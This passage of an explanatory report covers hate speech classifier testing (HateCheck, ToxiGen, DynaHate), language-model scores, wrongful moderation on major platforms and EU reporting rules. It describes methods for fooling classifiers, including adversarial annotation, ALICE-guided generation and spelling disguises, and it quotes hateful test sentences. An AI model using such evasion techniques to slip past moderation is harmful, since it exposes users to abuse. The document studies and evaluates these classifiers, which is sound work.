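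Ten trained annotators then checked the labels, five per case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 3,879 of the 3,901 cases. The researchers removed the other 22, along with every case from the same templates, so that no group would lose more cases than another. This left 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 harmless ones.

### Four examples

One test uses neutral mentions of a group, such as "I live with two Muslims". A classifier that flags this sentence is probably reacting to the identity term.

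Another test uses counter-speech that quotes hate, such as "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful". To pass, a classifier has to recognise that the writer rejects the quoted words.

The negation test includes "No Muslim deserves to die", which is harmless even though it names a group and mentions death. A separate test contains hateful sentences that negate something positive, such as the claim that a group's lives do not matter. A classifier that treats every "no" or "not" as a sign of harmless text would therefore fail the second test.

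Five tests contain hateful texts with altered spelling. The alterations are swapped letters ("haet" for "hate"), missing letters, missing spaces, extra spaces between letters, and digits or symbols in place of letters.

HateCheck tests for both bias and robustness, so a developer who makes a filter stricter about odd spellings can see in the same results whether it now flags more harmless sentences about minorities.

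### Results by test

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective, their two BERT models, and SiftNinja, Two Hat's commercial moderation service. For Perspective, they applied a threshold of 0.5 to the "identity attack" score, which is closer to hate speech than toxicity is. They tested the commercial models in December 2020 and January 2021. The table gives the share of cases that each classifier labelled correctly.

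| | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hateful cases** | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| Strong dislike of a group | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate with profanity | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Hate with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Spaces between letters | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
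| **Harmless cases** | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Profanity without hate | 99.0% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100% |
| Negated hateful statement | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Reclaimed slur | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| **All cases** | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

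Because 68.8% of the cases are hateful, a program that flagged everything would score 68.8% overall, which is better than either BERT model.

Perspective did well on most of the hateful cases but got more than half of the harmless ones wrong. It flagged every sentence saying that a group should be killed or driven out, but it also flagged 96% of the negated statements, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

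In the other tests, Perspective rarely flagged profanity that had no target, and it correctly passed 95% of insults to objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". It also passed most neutral mentions of a group. Strong language or an identity term alone usually did not trigger a flag, but the two together often did, whatever the sentence meant. Perspective even flagged 46% of positive statements such as "I love [group]".

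The BERT model trained on the 2017 tweets flagged almost four in five neutral mentions of identity terms, so it relied more on the term alone. SiftNinja behaved more like a keyword list. It missed nearly all hate without slurs, yet it flagged 81.5% of the reclaimed slurs, compared with 50% of the hateful ones. The two tests contain different mixes of slurs, which may explain part of that difference.

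These tests can't show whether an error comes from the training data or the model's design. However, the two BERT models have the same design and make different errors, so the data must explain much of the difference between them.

### Results by target group

The templates with a blank for a group produce 421 cases for each of the seven groups, identical except for the identity term.

| Group | BERT, 2017 tweets | BERT, 2018 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
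|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |

The model trained on the 2017 tweets made about twice as many errors on sentences about women as on sentences about other groups. Jigsaw's work had focused on groups whose harmless comments scored too high. Most of the 421 cases here are hateful, so the larger problem is that a group can get too little protection.

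Perspective and SiftNinja both treated the groups almost equally, but this is only weak evidence in SiftNinja's favor. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, count 325 hateful and 96 harmless cases among the 421, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right 22.8% of the time for every group. SiftNinja's results are only slightly better.

### Other languages

Jigsaw commissioned *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), which extends HateCheck to ten more languages. Native speakers adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally, and wrote 36,582 cases in all. They left out reclaimed slurs, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages. They also added tests for disguises that English lacks, such as Arabic written in Latin letters and numbers, or Mandarin characters split into their parts.

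The researchers trained a multilingual model on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. Its macro F1 for Spanish was 0.847 on held-out posts but only 0.695 on the new tests. It did worst in Hindi and Arabic, two languages for which it had no hate speech training data. In Hindi it labelled only 40% of positive statements about a group as non-hateful, and in Arabic only 10% of counter-speech that quoted hate.

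The bias also varied by language. In French, the model did worst on sentences about gay people and best on those about women. The English BERT model trained on the 2017 tweets had done worst on sentences about women. A developer who removes a bias in English can't assume that the same fix will work in other languages. The languages are not strictly comparable, though, because their test cases differ.

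Other researchers have extended the method to text that mixes languages. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) has 34 tests for Hindi, including six new multilingual ones, and every model in the study did very poorly on those six. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. In one of them, none of 12 language models recognised more than 42% of hateful slurs, although all 12 recognised at least 71% of hate that used profanity. Slurs are specific to a language, so training on English text is unlikely to help a model recognise them.

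More English training can make this worse. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) trained a language model on 36 English collections of hate speech and related text. It became much better at the English tasks but did worse than the original model on HateCheck in other languages. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each collection generally did better than both. The fully trained model got almost all harmless cases right but did poorly on slurs, whereas the 2022 model had flagged too much in Hindi and Arabic.

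### Test cases written by language models

Templates produce many sentences with nearly the same wording. *GPT-HateCheck* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to write messages "with diverse styles and lengths" for the same groups as HateCheck and for all of its tests except those on spelling. A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, then checked whether each message fitted its test. This is quicker than writing cases by hand, but errors by the checking model can leave wrong labels in the test.

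*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to produce a much larger collection of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended as toxic and half as harmless. About 98% contain no slurs or profanity, so a classifier can't rely on those words.

The researchers collected 20 to 50 example sentences for each group and each label. When they gave GPT-3 some of the harmless sentences about Muslims, for example, it wrote another of the same kind. For about 14,000 statements, they also used ALICE, a method that uses a toxicity classifier while GPT-3 is writing. As GPT-3 chooses each word, ALICE gives equal weight to how natural the word is and how far it pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. A prompt with toxic examples therefore produces a sentence that the classifier labels harmless.

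Most labels in ToxiGen come from the prompt used to generate the statement, not from a person who read the result, and human raters often disagree with them. In a sample of statements generated without ALICE, raters agreed with 95.2% of the harmless labels but only 67.7% of the toxic ones. At those rates, a classifier that always matched the raters would score only about 81% against ToxiGen's own labels. With ALICE, raters agreed with just 40.3% of the toxic labels, because the method often made statements less toxic as well as harder to classify. The part of ToxiGen that people have labelled, which began as a set of 792 statements, is therefore better for measuring a classifier.

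ToxiGen is also useful as training data. After training on it, a version of BERT made for abusive language improved its AUC on three collections that did not come from GPT-3, including a rise from 0.60 to 0.71 on one. On ToxiGen's own test set, its AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.96. Some of that larger gain probably came from learning patterns in GPT-3's writing, which would not help with posts by people.

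### People who write to fool the classifier

HateCheck and ToxiGen do not change after publication. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) instead built a dataset, now known as DynaHate, that became harder as the classifier improved.

The researchers began with a classifier trained on 11 existing collections. Twenty trained annotators typed in hateful and harmless texts, trying to find ones the classifier would get wrong, and saw its answers immediately. Other annotators checked the labels. The researchers then trained a new classifier with the added texts, and the annotators tried to find texts that it would get wrong too. Four such rounds produced 41,255 texts, 54% of them hateful.

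From the second round, half of the texts were minimal edits that reversed the correct label. An annotator might replace "black people" with "the local council" in an insult, or add "not". In the last two rounds, annotators also took inspiration from real hate sites.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the current classifier got wrong | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

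The error rate stopped falling after the third round, but the classifier may still have been improving, because the annotators were also getting better at fooling it. The labels also became less certain, as agreement between annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The researchers also used HateCheck to compare the classifiers on the same test cases. The first classifier got 60% of the cases right and the fourth got 95%, with similar results on hateful and harmless cases. However, the comparison is not fully independent, because in the second round the researchers had told annotators to exploit many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests, and 21 of the annotators' texts matched HateCheck cases apart from capital letters and punctuation.

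### What a pass proves

The fourth DynaHate classifier scored 95% on HateCheck, but its macro F1 on texts from the fourth round was 0.76. HateCheck's cases average fewer than nine words and usually make one clear point. Real posts can be long, refer to earlier messages or pictures, and mix slurs with jokes. They can also target groups that HateCheck leaves out.

Failing a HateCheck test is much more informative than passing one. A classifier that flags "I live with two Muslims" has a weakness that could affect real users, but one that accepts the sentence may still flag a longer post about a mosque. Röttger and colleagues recommend using HateCheck to supplement held-out data from real platforms.

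Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT models on half of HateCheck's own cases. The models then did very well on cases they had not seen, and they improved on individual tests and groups left out of training. But they did not improve on a whole family of related tests, such as both kinds of negation, when the entire family was left out. Their performance on real tweets also fell.

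One error came from HateCheck's design. All of its cases with altered spelling are hateful, so a model can pass those tests by treating unusual spelling as a sign of hate. One model gave a tweet asking for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters, a 1.5% probability of being hateful before the extra training and 98.6% after it.

Developers may have unintentionally trained language models on HateCheck, because its cases and labels are public on the code-sharing site GitHub and training data includes huge amounts of text from the web. Edman and colleagues distinguish between training on the texts alone and training on the texts with their labels. Training on the labels is more serious because the model could repeat the answers from memory.

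Outsiders can rarely find out whether a model's training data included the test cases. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports that methods that don't search the training data are ineffective at detecting contamination, and most commercial developers don't publish that data. A tester can reduce the risk by writing new cases and keeping them private, but then other researchers can't check the cases or compare their own results.

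### Scores in 2025 and 2026

At first, language models also made many errors on harmless contrasts. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for three openly available models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. On counter-speech that quotes hate, Llama-3 was wrong 94% of the time, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Perspective was wrong 84% of the time on the same test in 2020.

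The most recent scores are much higher. In September 2026, Wang and Song measured the balanced accuracy of four models from Chinese companies. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on harmless ones. Perspective's 2020 results give a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

| Model, September 2026 | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 |
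| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 |

Even MiniMax, which had the lowest score, was wrong on only 27 (16%) of the 173 counter-speech cases that quote hate. Contamination may have raised these scores, but the models had not memorised all the answers, because some models still treated the same sentence differently depending on the group it named.

Hy4's miss rate for hateful sentences about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other six groups on the same templates. The difference for DeepSeek was 4.4 points. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It gave similar pairs of explanations for 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the sentence about women and caught the others, though a model's explanation may not reveal what determined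 its answer.

Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the instructions. The gap for women narrowed slightly in both models, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition lists national origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 stopped flagging 13 hateful sentences about immigrants on the grounds that the definition did not mention immigrants. A platform that gives a language model a written policy could have the same problem with any group the policy omits.

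Some apparent bias came from the test itself. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. But most of those errors involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On templates shared by all seven groups, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

All four models also misclassified the same 26 cases. In 24 of these, they labeled abuse such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although it was aimed at individuals or at groups that HateCheck does not count as protected. Many platforms would remove such insults under another rule, so these errors matter less for moderation than missed hate against women.

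The best models score so close to the maximum on HateCheck that it can barely distinguish between them, and newer tests use less obvious hostility. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests models on hostility presented as reasoned argument that technically complies with a platform's policy. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 78.7 on hostile posts from existing collections and 10.7 on the hardest set of arguments.

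## Misfires on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

HateCheck uses specially written test sentences with known correct answers. When a platform removes a harmless post, however, the person who posted it usually learns only which rule it supposedly broke. The notice rarely shows which words were at fault or whether a person or a program made the decision. News reports often blame an algorithm anyway, with little evidence in several well-known cases.

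### An excerpt from the Declaration of Independence

In the days before 4 July 2018, the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, posted the US Declaration of Independence on Facebook in daily instalments. The first nine went up normally. Facebook removed the tenth and told the paper that the post broke its hate speech rules. The passage accuses King George III of turning "the merciless Indian Savages" against the colonists.

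Casey Stinnett, the managing editor, suspected that this phrase had set off an automatic filter. Facebook soon restored the post and apologised. A spokesperson called the removal a mistake and said the company processed millions of reports a week, but did not explain what had gone wrong.

The mention of reports suggests that a reader may instead have complained, and that a reviewer who didn't recognise the text may have removed it. This is plausible because Facebook reported that its software had found only 38% of the hate speech the company removed in the first quarter of 2018. That May, Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice-president, wrote that the technology still worked poorly for hate speech and that review teams had to check what it found. So even if software flagged the passage, a person may have approved the removal.

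The passage does describe a people as savages, which many hate speech rules forbid, so a classifier that flagged it would not necessarily have been wrong about the words. The mistake was overlooking that a newspaper was reproducing a historical document, and a human reviewer can make that mistake too.

### A chess channel on YouTube

On 28 June 2020, YouTube blocked one of its most popular chess channels, citing "harmful and dangerous" content. Antonio Radić, the Croatian who runs the channel, was presenting a podcast with the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura at the time. YouTube restored the channel within 24 hours and gave no specific reason. Radić suspected that software had mistaken chess talk such as "black against white" for a remark about race.

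The timing makes an automated decision more likely. YouTube had announced in March 2020 that it would rely more on software while the pandemic kept its reviewers away, and it removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice the usual number. But even if software made the decision, it could have reacted to the title or the images rather than the words, and the rule YouTube cited is separate from its rule on hate speech. YouTube never confirmed Radić's theory.

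Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh and Rupak Sarkar at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether such a mistake was possible. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2021), they collected 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five popular chess channels and ran two existing hate speech classifiers on them. They then read a random sample of 1,000 comments that at least one classifier had flagged and found that about 82% contained no hate speech. Words such as "black", "white", "attack" and "threat" seemed to trigger the errors, probably because the classifiers had seen little chess talk in training.

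The 82% figure is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of harmless comments that the classifiers flagged. The two can differ widely when abuse is rare. Suppose one chess comment in 1,000 is hateful, and a classifier catches every hateful comment and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Among 1,000 comments, it would flag one correctly and about five wrongly, so about 83% of its flags would be mistakes.

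The study therefore shows that classifiers can mistake chess talk for racism, but not that they often do. It also tested comments instead of videos, and neither classifier was YouTube's, so Radić's explanation remains plausible but unproven.

### "Black Lives Matter" in a TikTok profile

In July 2021, Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator on TikTok, filmed himself editing his profile for the Creator Marketplace, where brands look for people to promote their products. TikTok told him to remove inappropriate content when he entered phrases such as "Black Lives Matter" and "Black success", but not when he entered "supporting white supremacy".

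TikTok apologised and confirmed that a filter for phrases associated with hate speech was responsible. The company had mistakenly set the filter to ignore word order. A spokesperson told the news site Recode that Tyler's profile also contained the word "audience", which includes the letters "die", and that the filter had reacted to those letters together with "Black".

This is the same fault that makes crude filters block the name Scunthorpe. A rule presumably meant to catch threats against Black people instead rejected a Black man's description of himself. Such a rule would also explain why the filter accepted the phrase about white supremacy, which did not contain the forbidden combination. Tyler's test was close to a counterfactual pair, but the word "audience" elsewhere in the profile affected the result, which he could not have known.

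Of the three incidents, only the TikTok incident was confirmed to be caused by automated text filtering. TikTok described a filter that matched phrases, which may not have been a trained classifier. Nobody outside the company could check the filter's list of phrases, so it is unclear why the list apparently had no entry for white supremacy.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In spring 2021, Palestinians protested against the eviction of families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, and in May an 11-day war began in Gaza. Many people who tried to document the events on Facebook and Instagram found that their posts had disappeared. That September, the Oversight Board recommended an independent review. Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, to examine whether Meta had applied its rules without bias (Meta, 2022).

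BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (2022) found that Meta removed too much harmless Arabic content and left up too much Hebrew content that broke its rules. The Intercept's *Facebook Report Concludes Company Censorship Violated Palestinian Human Rights* (2022) quotes the finding that over-enforcement in Arabic was greater "on a per user basis", so the larger number of Arabic speakers doesn't explain the difference. Meta's systems proactively detected possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew.

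One cause was that Meta had a machine-learning classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Hebrew posts therefore depended more on other means of detection, such as user reports.

This can produce both errors. In an invented example, users post 10,000 messages each in Arabic and Hebrew, and 100 in each language break the rules. The Arabic classifier catches 60% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless messages. In Hebrew, the platform acts only on user reports.

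| Invented figures | Arabic, with a classifier | Hebrew, user reports only |
|---|---|---|
| Violating messages removed | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Harmless messages removed | 198 of 9,900 | 10 of 9,900 |
| Violating messages left up | 40 | 80 |

People write the same amount of abuse in Arabic and Hebrew, yet Arabic speakers lose almost 20 times as many harmless posts and Hebrew speakers see twice as much abuse stay up. A Hebrew classifier would catch more abuse, but it would also remove more harmless Hebrew posts. It would not reduce the 198 wrongful removals in Arabic, because that would require a better Arabic classifier or a higher threshold.

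BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for other dialects. The dialect is less common, and the training labels came from human reviewers who often lacked the knowledge to judge it. Sap and colleagues had found the same problem with African American English, where a classifier learned from raters who misread the dialect. Meta may also have sent flagged posts to reviewers who did not understand the dialect, so human review could repeat the classifier's errors.

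A wrongful removal could also add a "strike" to the user's account. Enough strikes made the user's other posts less visible, a harm that a single error rate for removals does not measure.

Some of the disparity came from Meta's rules. Its policy on dangerous organisations restricts praise and support for listed groups, and the list focuses heavily on Muslim and Middle Eastern ones. Hamas, a listed group, governs Gaza, so Palestinians are more likely than most people to mention it in ordinary political discussion. A classifier that applied this policy perfectly would still remove more Palestinian posts.

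People also made mistakes that looked like software errors. In May 2021 Instagram blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR later found that a worker at an outsourcing company had put the hashtag on a block list, which software then applied, according to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. Facebook said at the time that its algorithms had confused the mosque with the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed group, according to an Associated Press investigation, *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). BSR's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

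BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. Its evidence is stronger than the evidence for the Facebook and YouTube incidents because it had access to Meta's data and staff. However, it described the direction of the errors without publishing error rates for the two languages, so outsiders cannot tell how large the gap was or how much of it the classifiers caused.

### Meta's response and what happened next

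BSR made 21 recommendations, including one to develop a Hebrew classifier. Meta agreed to implement ten, partly implement four and assess the feasibility of six more, according to Lawfare. It declined to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should affect platforms' policies. Meta stated in a footnote to its response that publishing the response was not an admission of any of the findings. Meta (2025) published a further update on the recommendations that December.

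Meta reported in September 2023 that it had begun using a Hebrew classifier. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, Meta lowered the certainty its system needed to hide an Instagram comment as hostile from the usual 80% to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories, according to internal documents obtained by *The Wall Street Journal*. The documents also showed that Meta was not using its Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the classifier to work well.

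Meta faced a surge of hateful comments and may have accepted that it would also hide more harmless ones. But people in the Palestinian territories bore most of the harm from this setting, and BSR had said that the classifier probably handled their dialect badly.

Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025), in *Who Should Set the Standards?*, asked Arabic-speaking users for posts that Facebook had deleted. They collected 448, most of them about the conflict, and had ten Arab annotators judge each one. About 60% of the annotators thought the posts broke none of Facebook's rules, and 71% personally thought the posts needed no moderation. The gap suggests that some annotators recognised a violation but disagreed with the rule.

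These percentages are not Facebook's error rates, because people are more likely to submit a post if they think its removal was unfair, and the sample contains no posts that Facebook left up. The study also had no Hebrew posts for comparison and could not separate decisions by software from decisions by reviewers. It does show that speakers of the language Facebook was moderating often interpreted its rules differently than the company did.

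Some users responded by disguising harmless posts. Hassan Slaieh, a journalist in Gaza, avoided the usual Arabic words for "martyr" and "prisoner" and put symbols or spaces between the letters of militant groups' names. Others used an old form of Arabic script without the dots that distinguish many letters, which got past Instagram's hate speech filters, according to Facebook's internal documents. A filter that treated unusual spelling as a sign of abuse, as some models trained on HateCheck did, would have flagged these users' posts again.

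### What the leaked 77% figure measured

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, leaked thousands of pages of internal documents. One statistic from them is still cited as evidence of biased software. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an EFF article, attributes it to Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content.

The Associated Press, which had access to the documents, attributed the errors to outsourced human moderators, mostly Moroccan, who struggled with Arabic's 30 or so dialects and flagged inoffensive posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. A shorter version carried by MPR News (2021) also attributes the errors to "the moderators". In one case, reviewers wrongly flagged a set of posts in Egyptian dialect 90% of the time. The documents also include complaints that automated filters in the region produced "a lot of false positives",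 but the article gives no rate for them.

The Associated Press account is the better evidence, so the 77% figure should not be cited as a classifier's error rate. Human errors of this kind can still affect a classifier, because Meta trained its Arabic systems on reviewers' decisions.

It is also unclear what the leaked figure is a percentage of. Reviewers may have flagged 77% of the harmless posts they saw, which would be a false positive rate, or 77% of the posts they flagged may have been harmless. The second could be true even if reviewers judged nearly all harmless posts correctly. In the invented example above, the Arabic classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless messages, yet 198 of its 258 flags, or 77%, are mistakes.

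According to another leaked figure, Facebook found that it had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed. The error rate across all Arabic removals may be lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they believe they did nothing wrong. However, the staff who handled appeals may have missed many mistakes if they knew the dialects no better than the first reviewers.

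### Languages with too little moderation

In other languages, Facebook's main failure was missing abuse. It had no list of slurs and code words in Dari and Pashto, Afghanistan's two main languages, so it could not build filters for the worst violations. It had not translated its hate speech rules into those languages either, and the menus for reporting a post appeared only in English. In India, it often failed to act on anti-Muslim posts because it lacked moderators and filters for Hindi and Bengali.

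A shortage of speakers also makes wrongful removals harder to correct. The Oversight Board described a newspaper's post that Meta had removed for supposedly praising a dangerous organisation. A second reviewer rejected the appeal, and the post was then queued for a system Meta uses to find its own mistakes. Fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers worked on that system at the time, and nobody there looked at the post.

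### Meta's move to newer AI systems

Meta now relies much more on language models, which it expects to narrow these gaps. AI systems were handling half of its content review by June 2026, and the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, based on the same *Financial Times* reporting, gives a narrower target of over 90% for some types of content.

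Meta (2026) announced in March that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas earlier ones covered about 80 languages. Meta says they can also adapt to regional slang and code words. This would help where Meta previously had no classifier. But a system can accept text in a language and still classify it poorly, as Multilingual HateCheck showed for Arabic. The test results Meta published in March covered scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and adult content, but they did not cover hate speech or compare languages.

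Meta employees told the *Guardian* in November 2026 that the systems wrongly remove posts, particularly outside English. They also said that staff cuts had shrunk some teams to two-thirds or half of their former size, Harrison Dupré reports, and had made it harder for users to get a mistake corrected, even if they knew someone at the company. An insider quoted by the *Financial Times* had also complained that the models made harmless posts less visible without removing them.

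Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and found 10% more violations.

### How to compare the two accounts

An AI system could make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers overall and still do worse in some languages. Suppose that human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 on posts in widely spoken languages and 10 on posts in all others. If the AI system makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, it makes 87 mistakes in total.

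| Invented figures | Human reviewers | AI system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in widely spoken languages | 90 | 72 | −20% |
| Mistakes in other languages | 10 | 15 | +50% |
| All mistakes | 100 | 87 | −13% |

The total falls by the 13% that Meta reported, while people who write in the other languages are worse off. There is no evidence that Meta's results have this pattern, but the company would have to publish separate figures for each language to rule it out.

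Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June. These figures are worldwide averages across all types of violation, and they don't measure how much abuse the systems missed.

Meta does collect some of the necessary data. Its *Precision* (2025) says that the company samples posts it has acted on, in multiple languages, and has people label them again. Two people may review the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that Meta estimates precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies each error rate by the number of removals and adds up the results. Meta could use the same method for languages, although less widely used languages would need larger samples.

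Averages over time also hide problems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) acknowledges that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025. The report does not identify the languages or rules affected.

A fair comparison would also need to specify who the human reviewers are. Meta says that before it deploys a system, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, but the 13% figure came with no description of the reviewers. Doing better than them would be impressive if they were specialists who speak the dialect, but not if they were like the reviewers who misjudged the Egyptian posts.

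The human reviewers and the AI system should judge the same random sample of posts, including posts that no system has flagged, since otherwise nobody can measure missed abuse. Fluent speakers who don't know which decisions came from the AI should then decide the right answers. Meta's models learned from past human decisions, according to The Decoder, so if the graders share the earlier reviewers' misunderstandings, the models will get credit for repeating them.

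If humans wrongly flagged 10% of harmless posts and the AI wrongly flagged 8.7% (13% fewer), a study that gave them separate samples would need roughly 7,900 harmless posts for each, in every language, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having both judge the same posts could reduce that number, but a few hundred posts per language would still reveal only large differences.

The test should cover the model the platform currently uses. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, so results for one may not hold for the other.

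The employees' accounts describe kinds of error without estimating how common those errors are, and people who handle complaints see far more mistakes than correct decisions. The accounts are a good reason to test particular languages, but they can't show whether the old system was better.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs have asked for part of this evidence. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform "across different cultures and conflict zones". Other groups worry more about missed abuse. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a submission to the Board by CyberWell, which campaigns against online antisemitism, warns that language models may miss coded hate, such as a juice box emoji used to mean "Jews" because "juice" sounds similar.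 A comparison that counted only wrongful removals would not show how much abuse the models miss.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

The EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on the duties of online services, makes platforms publish some information about errors.

| | Article 15 | Article 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Most online services, except small companies | Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
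| How often | At least once a year | Every six months |
| Error figures | Indicators of the accuracy of automated moderation and its possible error rate | The same indicators |
| Required breakdown of those figures | None by language or group | By official language of the member states |

Article 42 applies to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, and also requires them to report how many moderators they have for each of those languages. Article 15 requires services to report how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed.

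The Act does not define the error rate. A platform could estimate it by relabeling a random sample of posts, or it could count a removal as an error only if the user appealed and won. The second method gives a low figure when few people appeal, even if many removals were wrong. If users found it harder to get mistakes corrected, as Meta's employees suggest, the error rate measured this way would appear to fall. Since July 2025 platforms have had to collect their data in a standard format, which makes the reports easier to compare, but the error rates are comparable only if the companies measure errors in the same way.

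Neither article requires a platform to report error rates by the group affected, such as how often it wrongly removes posts about Muslims or gay people, or posts in a minority dialect. The breakdown by language would not have exposed the disparity that BSR found, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official language of a member state. Millions of people in the EU speak Arabic, but a platform can comply with Article 42 without publishing a separate error rate for posts in Arabic.

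A platform could label a sample of posts by the groups they mention, as Jigsaw did with Civil Comments. Reporting errors by author would be hard, since platforms may say they don't know their users' religion or sexual orientation, and European privacy law restricts the collection of such data.

Another part of the Act, Article 17, would help establish why content was removed. It requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal, including whether software detected the content or took part in the decision. If it had applied in 2020, YouTube would have had to tell Radić, who lives in Croatia, whether automated systems were involved, but not necessarily which words, if any, triggered them.

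Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess whether their services, including their moderation systems, pose risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. It does not prescribe error rates for each group, but Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data to study these risks. Platforms do not have to publish error rates for Arabic dialects, but researchers could calculate them from a sample of moderated posts relabeled by fluent speakers.

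## The 2025 audit of five commercial moderation services

Many newspapers, forums and smaller websites use another company's moderation service, which scores texts for categories such as hate speech, threats or insults. Anyone with an account can send test texts to such a service, so researchers can examine it without the company's help. This is called a black-box audit because the tester can only send texts and read what comes back.

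In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using English texts that came mainly from four existing collections. They compared results for eight groups: women, disabled people, LGBTQIA+ people, and Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino and Muslim people.

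The audit first measured error rates, then swapped identity terms, and finally estimated how much each word contributed to the mistakes. It ran the first two experiments in both spring and summer and got consistent results.

### The four collections of text

Two of the collections were Civil Comments, which Jigsaw had used to test Perspective, and ToxiGen, a set of statements written by a language model. The other two contain social media posts.

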